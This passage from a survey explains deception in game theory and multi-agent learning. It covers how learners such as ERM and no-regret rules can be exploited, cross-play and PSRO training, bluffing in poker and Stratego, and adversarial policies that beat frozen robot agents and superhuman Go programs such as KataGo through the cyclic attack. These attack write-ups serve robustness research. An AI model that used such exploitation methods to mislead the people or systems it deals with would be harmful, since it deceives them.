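In another version, every listener is strategic, but lying has consequences for the speaker, such as legal penalties. Speakers still inflate their claims, but listeners discount them correctly, so nobody is deceived. Exaggeration alone is therefore poor evidence of deception, which also depends on how listeners interpret the claims.

Crawford describes a similar process with simple reasoners. A sender who expects to be believed adds $b$ to the truth. A listener who expects this subtracts $b$ from the message, a sender who expects that adds $2b$, and so on. Because everyone's reasoning starts from the literal meaning, messages are more truthful and listeners more trusting than equilibrium theory predicts.

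### Listeners who know the average but not the pattern

Credulous listeners have false beliefs about how often people lie, which experience might correct. In *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), the victims' knowledge is already correct but coarse. They know how another player behaves on average over a group of situations, but not how the behaviour varies within the group, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know. Ettinger and Jehiel compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and neglect their situation.

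In an invented example, half of all advisers always tell the truth. The other half are dishonest and advise each client for ten rounds, telling the truth in the first five and lying in the last five, starting with the sixth, when the stakes are high. A client knows that dishonest advisers lie half the time, but she wrongly assumes that they lie at random. After five true statements, she thinks the odds are 32 to 1 that her adviser is honest, because a random liar has only a 1 in 32 chance of telling the truth five times in a row. She therefore puts the chance of a lie in the sixth round at about 1.5%. It is actually 50%, because both kinds of adviser always tell the truth in the first five rounds, so those rounds give her no evidence about which kind she has.

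Meeting more advisers doesn't necessarily help this client. Unless she records when dishonest advisers lie, instead of pooling the rounds, she will keep finding that they lie half the time. A fully rational client would know that early honesty doesn't prove an adviser is honest, and would be on her guard in the sixth round.

The 2005 working-paper version, *Towards a theory of deception*, shows that players can have reason to build a reputation in this way even in zero-sum games, where commitment has no value. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) extends the approach to games with several stages and private information. One problem for future work is to explain why people group situations as they do, because a theory that doesn't predict the groupings can't predict which tricks a given person will fall for.

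### Deceiving an opponent who counts

The count-based learners that Ahmadi and colleagues study have a similar weakness, since they ignore the order of the other player's moves. The main example is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the rule from rock-paper-scissors of playing whatever would have done best against the past counts. ERM is the best rule if the moves come from a fixed random source, such as a biased die, but it can fail badly if another player chooses them with the rule in mind.

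The benchmark for the deception bonus is what the best announced odds earn when the opponent best-responds to them, which economists call the Stackelberg value. If $V$ is that value per round, the bonus over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)\;-\;T\,V,$$

where $a_t$ is the deceiver's move in round $t$ and $b_t$ is the learner's response to the history so far.

One of their games is like guessing which hand holds a coin. The hider picks left or right, and the guesser wins 1 from the hider if she guesses correctly and loses 1 to the hider if she is wrong. She can also decline to guess, which gives her a tiny payoff and the hider 0. The best odds for the hider to announce are 50:50. The guesser then declines, so the hider earns 0.

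The guesser now uses ERM and breaks ties in favor of left, then right, then declining. The hider alternates hands, starting with the right.

| Round | Earlier hides (left, right) | Guesser's choice | Coin is in | Hider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Left | Right | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | Right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | Decline | Right | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Right | Left | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | Decline | Right | 0 |
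| 6 | 2, 3 | Right | Left | 1 |

The last two rows then repeat indefinitely, so the hider earns about 1/2 per round, and no other sequence earns more against this guesser. The hider uses each hand equally often, like an honest player who announces 50:50. All of the profit comes from the order of the hands, which anyone watching could see. Against an opponent who noticed the pattern, the same sequence would lose 1 every round.

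Changing the payoffs can make the bonus as large as one likes. Ahmadi and colleagues add a third move for the hider, which wins a jackpot from the guesser if she has declined. The hider plays right, then left, then takes the jackpot in round 3. Declining has then done so badly that the guesser never does it again. She goes back to guessing by the counts, and the hider wins every remaining round. Honest play earns almost nothing in this game, because a guesser who knew the odds would stop declining unless the jackpot move was extremely rare.

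In other games there is no bonus. If one of the learner's options is best whatever the other player does, she always chooses it, so manipulating her expectations doesn't change her choice.

Some profitable sequences of moves require giving up immediate reward first. In one game, the first player always earns more immediately from one move than from the other, and playing it every time earns 1 per round. Alternating the two earns nothing in half the rounds and a large payoff $B$ in the other half. A program that maximised only its immediate reward would never discover the alternating strategy. But announcing the worse move with a probability slightly above 1/2 would also earn nearly $B/2$ per round, so deception adds little here, and both strategies require planning.

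Finding the best deception against a learner that uses ERM is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently), even in zero-sum games. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best payoff is also NP-hard. In one game with five moves, the deceiver needs 12,901 rounds to collect the only reward available. This difficulty gives the learner limited protection, because a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in ordinary cases. When the deceiver has only a few moves, it can find the exact answer with a table that lists the best total payoff for each combination of how many times each move has been played. For two moves over 100 rounds, the table needs about 10,000 entries.

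The deceiver doesn't need to know the learner's exact rule either. If the rule belongs to a known, fairly small family and the learner has a short memory, the deceiver can try the sequence suited to each rule and shift towards those with higher payoffs. In the long run, this method gets at least about half of the best possible payoff. The proof assumes that the deceiver has a neutral move that can clear the learner's memory.

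Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against ERM in games with random payoffs, using 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was substantial in zero-sum games, where it rose with the number of moves available, and consistently low in games where the two players' payoffs were independent. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner did not become harder to fool with experience.

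### Learning rules that are harder to exploit

ERM is unusually easy to exploit. A learner's regret is what the best single option would have earned over all the rounds, minus what the learner earned. Under a "no-regret" rule, average regret per round shrinks towards zero, however the other player behaves. The guesser in the coin game has high regret because she loses about 1/2 per round, when she could have declined every time and lost nothing.

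Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that nobody can earn a lasting bonus against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. The coin game is close enough to zero-sum for the same reasoning to apply. A guesser who always declines loses nothing, so a no-regret guesser's average loss must fall towards zero, and the hider's average profit falls with it. The large bonuses in random zero-sum games therefore come from a weakness of ERM that no-regret rules don't have. Adding suitable random noise to the past totals before picking the leader makes ERM no-regret, and the resulting rule is called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader.

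Outside zero-sum games, a learner's low regret isn't always enough to keep the other player from earning more than the benchmark. Many common no-regret rules, including Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and the widely used Multiplicative Weights, are "mean-based": they rarely choose an option whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Deng and colleagues proved that in some games a player can earn more per round, on average, than the benchmark against any mean-based learner.

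A small example shows how this can happen. The first player chooses up or down. The learner can bet on up, bet on down or abstain. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner bets on up | Learner bets on down | Learner abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The first player can't profit here by announcing its odds. It gains only when it plays down and the learner abstains, but a learner who knows the odds abstains only if the probability of down is 1/2 or less. At those odds, the first player's average payoff is at most zero.

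Suppose instead that the first player plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. The learner soon settles on betting up. By round 500, betting up has a total of 50, abstaining has 0 and betting down has −500. After the switch, betting up loses its lead in about 50 rounds, leaving abstaining with the highest total. Betting down is now the right choice, but it lost so much in the first half that its total climbs back to zero only at the very end. The learner therefore abstains for about 450 rounds, and the first player earns 2 in each of them, or about 0.9 per round over the whole game.

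The learner ends with about zero. No single option would have done better over the 1,000 rounds, so she has no regret by the usual measure. We can see her mistake only by looking at the rounds in which she abstained, when betting down would have earned about 450.

A stronger standard, called no-swap-regret, covers this kind of mistake. A learner meets it if the average gain she could have made by swapping each option for some other one, in every round where she chose it, shrinks towards zero. Deng and colleagues proved that nobody can earn a lasting bonus against such a learner in any finite two-player game of this type. The same holds for any no-regret learner with only two options, since the two standards are then equivalent. This protection isn't hard to obtain, because a known procedure converts any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one.

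*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) characterises the learning rules that prevent the other player from exceeding the benchmark, including in games where the learner has private information, such as how much she values a product. A rule that adapts quickly or has low regret does not necessarily do this.

A manipulator also has to find out what works. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) studies how long a player needs to discover the best odds to commit to by watching a learner respond. In one family of games, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of moves against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. The likely reason is that a mean-based learner responds to the whole history, so each new experiment has to outweigh all the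 earlier ones. A no-swap-regret learner can therefore be easier to learn about, even though it is harder to trick. A mean-based learner's slow response gives some protection against a manipulator new to it, but little against a program that has already practised on thousands of copies of the same learning rule.

### What an unexploitable learner still gives away

A learner who denies the deceiver any bonus over the benchmark may still be deceived in the wider sense, because the benchmark can itself include misleading messages. In Arnold's product game, it includes the seller's theoretical bluffing rate, which leaves the buyer no better off than if she had never bought anything.

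Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a player facing any no-regret learner can earn almost the benchmark (the Stackelberg value) per round. The player commits to the benchmark odds, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then gives the learner a lower expected payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose it only in a vanishing share of rounds. The guarantee can fail against several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two, in which the player earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value.

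Arnold's live buyers bought less for the rest of the game after a single bluff, which none of these learning rules does deliberately. A no-regret learner keeps buying as long as buying has earned at least as much as refusing, so a seller who stays just within that limit can keep bluffing. A buyer who refuses to buy after a bluff may miss some worthwhile purchases, but if the seller expects her to refuse, even the bluffs that the no-regret benchmark allows can stop being profitable.

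## Experiments comparing fixed opponents, self-play and populations

Unlike the learning rules in these theorems, neural networks are too complex to analyse on paper, so researchers usually test how much a trained policy depends on its training opponent by running it against opponents it has never played.

### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table has a row for each trained policy and a column for each opponent, and each cell gives the average result between the two. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate every cell exactly. This example uses three fixed second players. The folder and the caller from before never bluff, and with the Queen the folder folds to every bet while the caller calls every bet. The "maniac" also calls every bet with the Queen, but bluffs with every Jack. A separate learner trains as the first player against each opponent until it reaches a best response. If betting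 and checking the King do equally well, the learner bets. The entries are average winnings in chips per six hands.

| Learner's training opponent | Against the folder | Against the caller | Against the maniac | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | +1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Caller | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Maniac | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| None (equilibrium policy) | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

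Each learner wins 1 from the opponent it trained against. The learners lose 1 on average against the other two fixed players, so the average transfer gap is 2.

All three learners have a gap, but only the one trained against the folder ever bluffs. We can isolate the effect of bluffing by comparing this learner with the one trained against the caller. Both bet every King and fold every Queen to a bet, and they differ only in that the learner trained against the folder also bets every Jack. Subtracting the other learner's row from its row shows that this bluffing gains 1 against the folder and loses 2 against each of the other fixed players.

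In a large game, the best response to a policy may be impossible to compute. Researchers then freeze the policy and train a new opponent, called an exploiter, only to beat it, as Timbers and colleagues did in poker. The exploiter's winnings are a lower limit on what a best response could win. If it wins nothing, the policy may be hard to exploit, or the exploiter may have been trained badly.

Cross-play can also reveal overfitting when neither player is fixed. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same experiment several times, changing only the random seed. In each run, two agents learned together. The researchers then paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another. If $\bar D$ is the average combined score of agents that trained together and $\bar O$ is the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

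$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They call this effect joint policy correlation. In their laser tag game, agents see only part of a small map, and each scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, the combined score fell from 30.4 with a familiar partner to 20.0 with an unfamiliar one, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the losses were 63% and 72%. Two other games, in which agents collected apples or walked to a destination, required little coordination and showed almost no loss.

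The strangers had trained in the same way as the familiar partners, so they weren't stronger players. Players lose no points when they are hit in laser tag, so a lower combined score reflects poorer coordination rather than a defeat. The experiment shows that learners can overfit to a partner that is itself learning, but it provides no evidence about deception.

### Fictitious play, PSRO and leagues

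One simple remedy is to replace the opponent each time the learner beats it, but this can lead to the same cycling as naive self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing an opponent that always plays rock learns to always play paper, the next learns to always play scissors, and the next returns to rock.

Fictitious play avoids the cycle by having the learner find, in each round, a best response to the average of all earlier policies, which is then added to the average. In practice, the opponent picks one earlier policy at random before each game and uses it for the whole game. Starting from rock, the first response is paper. Against an even mixture of rock and paper, the best response is paper again, and once paper is common enough, scissors becomes best. The mixture slowly approaches a third of each. In any two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average shrinks towards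 zero, although the latest policy may still be highly exploitable. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) uses two networks, one that learns the best response and one that imitates the average of past best responses.

Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), chooses the mixture more selectively:

1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play all the policies against each other and record the results in a cross-play table.
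3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only move is to choose a policy, and solve it for a mixture, for example an equilibrium.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock next adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next addition is scissors. The population then contains every move, and its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no new policy can beat. Three policies are enough here, but a large game may require an enormous population.

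Changing step 3 of the same loop produces the other methods. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the endless cycle, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture can give some policies no weight, so later learners never practise against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guaranteed every policy a minimum weight.

In laser tag, a faster version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies in parallel reduced the loss from playing with an unfamiliar partner to between 5% and 15%. On the largest map, the combined score with unfamiliar partners rose from 5.7 to 15.9, while the score with familiar partners fell from 20.2 to 18.7. Much of the benefit came from the first few levels. Three levels reduced the loss on that map from 72% to 25%, and five did almost as well as ten.

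In Leduc poker, NFSP eventually reached lower exploitability than the PSRO methods, but the PSRO methods won more against a set of fixed players. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that PSRO's policies learn to recognise a weak opponent during the game and respond to it. The trade-off between low exploitability and winning more against fixed players is similar to the one in a restricted Nash response.

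A league adds "exploiters", learners whose narrower task is to beat the main agents. The main agents train against a mixture of current and past policies, and copies of the exploiters join that pool, so the main agents have to learn to deal with them. An exploiter can be useful even if it plays poorly overall, because its narrow trick exposes a weakness in the main agents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II, used a league of this kind. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaStar's method as inspired by PSRO.

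### An early deception task

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, had tried a simpler way to vary the opponents. In one of their test games, "physical deception", two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target, but an adversary doesn't. The agents earn more when one of them is close to the target and less when the adversary is close to it. If they both head for the target, they reveal which landmark it is. Pairs trained with the researchers' new method learned to cover both landmarks, so the adversary could learn little from their positions.

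This deception worked better on an adversary trained with an older method than on one trained with the new method. The first reached the target in 16% of episodes against these pairs and the second in 39%, although the pairs covered the target about equally well against both.

The researchers then trained ensembles, in which each player had several sub-policies and used one, chosen at random, in each training episode. Against deceivers with a single policy, an adversary trained as an ensemble spent 5.55 time steps per episode at the target, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with a single policy. Against deceivers also trained as ensembles, the difference was much smaller (4.44 compared with 4.10). Deceivers that had practised against only one adversary policy therefore did worse against a more versatile opponent. The differences are modest, and none of the adversaries could adapt during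 the test.

### SPIRAL: a language model against Gemini and against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed opponents with self-play for training language models. The models trained on three two-player, zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game), with a reward only at the end of each game. In self-play, a single model played both sides.

For self-play to work, the researchers had to correct for the built-in advantage one side often has, such as the first move in tic-tac-toe. They kept a running average of results for each side of each game and rewarded the model for doing better than that average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

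Other runs used a fixed opponent, either a random player or one of two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The table compares win rates for the run against Gemini with those for self-play, where the learner played against a copy of itself from 16 training steps earlier.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its recent self |
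|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether playing games improves reasoning in general. After self-play on all three games, the model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Imitating 25,000 games won by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Training against a random player didn't help. Training against Mistral or Gemini helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those from self-play. The researchers think the learner had found patterns to exploit in its fixed opponent and had stopped learning anything more general.

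That may be true, but the win rates don't show it, because a learner that is simply getting better at the games will also win more often against a fixed opponent. Some of the early improvement may just come from learning to give valid answers. In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the untrained model won less often against a related Gemini model than a random player did, so it was probably losing some games through invalid answers. The win rates against Gemini are also all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they may come from a small number of games.

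The self-play win rates are even less informative, because a policy that plays a near-copy of itself wins about half the time whether it is improving, not changing or cycling through the same strategies.

A cross-play table would be a better test, with both kinds of learner facing the same unfamiliar opponents. Liu and colleagues report something close to this. Averaged over several games, the self-play model outperformed the models trained against Mistral and Gemini. This suggests that the model learned less from training against a fixed opponent, but exploitation may not be the cause. At step 16 the learner was losing every game to Gemini, and when every game ends in the same result, the learner gets almost no information about which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner.

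The experiment didn't measure deception either. In Truth and Deception, one of the test games, the model trained by self-play on all three training games won 84% of the time against Gemini-2.0-Flash, up from 50% before training. But a model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 80%, and an instruction-tuned model that hadn't trained on the games won 76%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something more general than practice at deception.

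One of the published poker transcripts shows a poor understanding of bluffing. The model holds the Jack and reasons that a bet might exploit the other player's "aggressive calling pattern", but it shouldn't bluff a player who calls too often.

### Big 2 and the 7,000-run comparison

In the card game Big 2, an agent trained by self-play did better against a scripted player than an agent trained only against that player, although the second agent should do best if a fixed opponent's weaknesses are easy to find. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* reports the small advantage for self-play described earlier and a larger one for a stronger agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that directly raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected. Against three copies of the scripted player Smart, the self-play agent won 43.5%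 of its games and the agent trained only against Smart won 37.8%, where a player as good as Smart would win 25%. Self-play was also better against two weaker scripted players.

The agent trained only against Smart had evidently not found a best response after 320,000 games. The self-play learner had roughly four times as many decisions to learn from in the same number of games, because it controlled all four seats and learned from each, while the fixed-opponent learner controlled only one.

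Each result also comes from a single training run, and the gap is about as large as the effect of one training setting, a small bonus that the better self-play agent received for keeping its choices random. Without this bonus, self-play won only 37.1% against Smart. The result is still a useful warning for studies of deception. If a short training run against a fixed opponent produces few tricks, the learner may not have found the opponent's weaknesses, so the opponent isn't necessarily hard to trick.

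The evidence is stronger on whether self-play needs methods such as NFSP and PSRO to prevent cycling. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five two-player games with hidden information: Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The games have millions of distinct situations, but the researchers wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly, usually in under two minutes, so they didn't have to rely on a trained exploiter.

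NFSP, PSRO and two other specialised methods did not outperform PPO or two other ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play. In direct matches, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, PPO beat NFSP by 0.09 to 0.28 per game and PSRO by 0.28 to 0.49. The three policy-gradient methods performed almost equally well.

The likely reason is that these methods already dampen the cycles by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random and limiting how much it can change in one update. A rock-paper-scissors player trained this way can't jump from always playing rock to always playing paper. Rudolph and colleagues used a stronger reward for randomness than is usual in single-player problems, which may explain why earlier studies got disappointing results from the same methods.

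The paper cautions against generalising too far. Four of the five games are similar, each run lasted only 10 million steps, and newer versions of PSRO might do better. All the games are also two-player and zero-sum, so the results don't show whether plain self-play would work for haggling. The study does show that a simple form of self-play can be enough. But every method it compared trained against changing opponents, so it didn't test whether training against a fixed opponent would work as well.

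Plain self-play has also worked in a much larger game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. The agent beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The first series lasted 256 games, which gave the human a reasonable chance to look for a repeated weakness.

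### Bluffing in Stratego

Stratego best shows what kind of bluffing remains after strong self-play. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. Until then, a player can judge an enemy piece only by how it moves, so the opponent can bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were strong.

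In 2022 Perolat and colleagues trained a program called DeepNash to play Stratego entirely by self-play, with a method designed to approach an equilibrium. They describe three bluffs from its games against people. In the first, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a very weak piece, as though the Scout were the 10, the highest-ranked piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, the only piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy. In the second, the opponent mistook DeepNash's real 10 for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout toward the opponent's 10 as if the Scout were the Spy, which helped DeepNash capture a different piece.

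These are selected examples, and Perolat and colleagues don't report how often such bluffs occurred or succeeded. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online games, but its opponents had little reason to look for its weaknesses. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), they didn't know that they were playing a program or that its policy was fixed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

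Sokota and colleagues built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, and tested it under harder conditions. Ataraxos trained by self-play with a policy-gradient method that gradually reduces both the reward for randomness and the size of the updates. It also searches ahead before each move. It played Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. The researchers told Niemeijer that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. They spread 20 games over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and paid him a bonus for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

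Niemeijer also played a shorter version, Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and calls for more bluffing. Over 50 games, Ataraxos without its search won 26, lost 21 and drew 3. He then played 50 games against the version with search, which used the same starting positions and a similar style. Ataraxos won 31, lost 14 and drew 5. Search had made the program stronger, so we can't tell how much Niemeijer had learned, but he hadn't found a weakness that let him win most of the games.

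Ataraxos still bluffs. Human players noticed that it uses some common bluffs less often than people do, but uses others that people consider far too risky. They also found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. These are the players' impressions rather than counts. Ataraxos surrounds its flag with bombs in about two thirds of games and leaves it less protected in the rest. As with an equilibrium bluff, an opponent who knows these odds still doesn't know the arrangement in a particular game. DeepNash also occasionally left its flag without bombs, which expert players thought was sensible because it makes the flag harder to find.

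### Which bluffs survive

Strong self-play doesn't eliminate bluffing in poker because an equilibrium policy can require bluffs, as in the Kuhn poker example. Good training therefore has to produce some bluffs and keep them in proportion to honest bets.

In self-play, the extra bluffs that work against the folder wouldn't last, because the second player would soon learn to call. The coin hider's strict alternation and similar patterns should disappear for the same reason. Cheap talk should also stop working between players with directly opposed interests. A bluff in poker or Stratego can still work because the player makes the same moves as they would with a strong hand or piece, and the opponent has to respond to them.

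Evidence from large-scale poker is consistent with this, though less direct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Libratus, a program that beat champion players in 2017, made bets larger than the pot ("overbets"), which weren't then part of top-level play. Players can overbet with a very strong hand or as a bluff, and the account doesn't distinguish between the two. But it shows that a tactic can look reckless to experts and still be sound.

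When Ataraxos searches, it simulates the rest of the game with its own network playing both sides, and a penalty normally keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have played. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 that the network reached without search. The search had begun to choose moves that worked only because of peculiarities in its own network. Even a superhuman program can therefore become much weaker if it plays too close to a best response against a frozen copy of itself.

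Randomness also matters during training. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the reward for randomness too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but its play became predictable and often easy to exploit.

None of this proves that Ataraxos is close to unexploitable. A program trained to beat one frozen agent can try millions of ideas, compared with the few a human champion can try in 20 games. Such training has exposed serious weaknesses in superhuman Go programs.

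## Strategies trained to beat one frozen agent

Researchers can also test how specialised a winning trick is by training an exploiter only to beat one frozen agent, then having it play other opponents. They call the frozen agent the victim and the exploiter an adversarial policy, or attacker. If the attacker beats the victim but loses to much weaker players, it is winning through a weakness of the victim, not general skill.

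### Humanoids that win lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat simulated robots that had learned competitive games by self-play. In one game, a humanoid tries to cross a finish line while another tries to block it. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and earned a reward only for winning. It had no access to the internals of the victim's network.

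In the running game, the attacker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, and the runner falls over without any contact. The attacker won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1%, so the runner could cope with odd behaviour in general, but not with the particular postures the attacker had found.

To test whether the runner was losing because of what it saw, the researchers masked its view so that it always saw its opponent in a typical starting position, whatever the opponent was doing. This made the runner worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But against the attacker, which played as before, the masked runner won 99% of games.

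The trick depends on how freely the attacker can move. In sumo wrestling, an attacker that falls over loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle the kneeling attacker in 88% of games, but attackers won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than normal opponents did. Attackers did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer joint positions it could use to confuse its victim (15 instead of 24), although four legs presumably also make a wrestler harder to topple.

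### Two attacks on KataGo

These robots were not especially capable, so a stronger victim might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. They capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A player can also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

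KataGo learned by self-play. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With no search it plays like a weak professional, and beyond about 128 visits it is superhuman. The attacker could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network for what it would play in any position, and used the results in its own search. The attacker trained first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

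The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It takes one corner and leaves weak stones scattered through the territory that KataGo seems to control. Human players would agree that those stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules used in these games, stones generally stay on the board unless a player captures them, so KataGo gets no points for that territory. KataGo passes anyway, and the attacker then passes and wins on points.

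KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play, so its losses were more than a technicality. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it predicted a win by 134 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by 86. But the attack had little effect once KataGo used even a small amount of search, and a hand-written rule against passing while the result was still open stopped the attack completely.

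Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. This attacker builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network doesn't detect when it has gone all the way round a loop, so it counts the same empty points several times and rates the group as very safe.

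This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman program, at 4,096 visits and without the passing rule. KataGo still lost 72% of games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Finding the attack took much more compute than finding the passing trick, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

### The same trick against other players

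Both attackers are poor at Go. A novice on the research team beat each of them, and the cyclic attacker reached only a beginner's rank in more than 2,300 games on a public server. They were at some disadvantage because they planned as if their human opponents would play like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

Without any further training, the cyclic attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker struggled partly because it still predicted KataGo's replies, and these programs replied differently.

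Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the same plan without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The plan also worked against Leela Zero, and other people have since used it against several more programs. The weakness was therefore more widely shared than the attacker's 6% win rate against Leela Zero suggested. The attacker did poorly there largely because its play was closely adjusted to KataGo, whereas a person who understood the plan could adapt it to a new opponent.

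The passing attacker became more specialised as it trained. By the end it won almost every game against the latest KataGo, but only about 22% of games against an older, weaker version. One very early version of KataGo also resisted a forerunner of the cyclic attack better than its stronger successors did, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones.

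### Known attacks and new ones

A defence can work against the attacker it was trained on and fail against a new one. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against a mixture of the attacker and the normal blocker, and the attacker's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) took the change of tactics as a sign of real improvement and suggested repeating the cycle.

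Similarly, from December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack. This extra training took about 1,155 days of computing on a single graphics processor, more than the roughly 750 days the original attacker had needed, starting from nothing, to win 65% of games against the undefended program.

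Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which had continued for another year. For the second, they followed the cycle Gleave had suggested. They retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this nine times. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. The table gives results for attackers trained against the finished programs.

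| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
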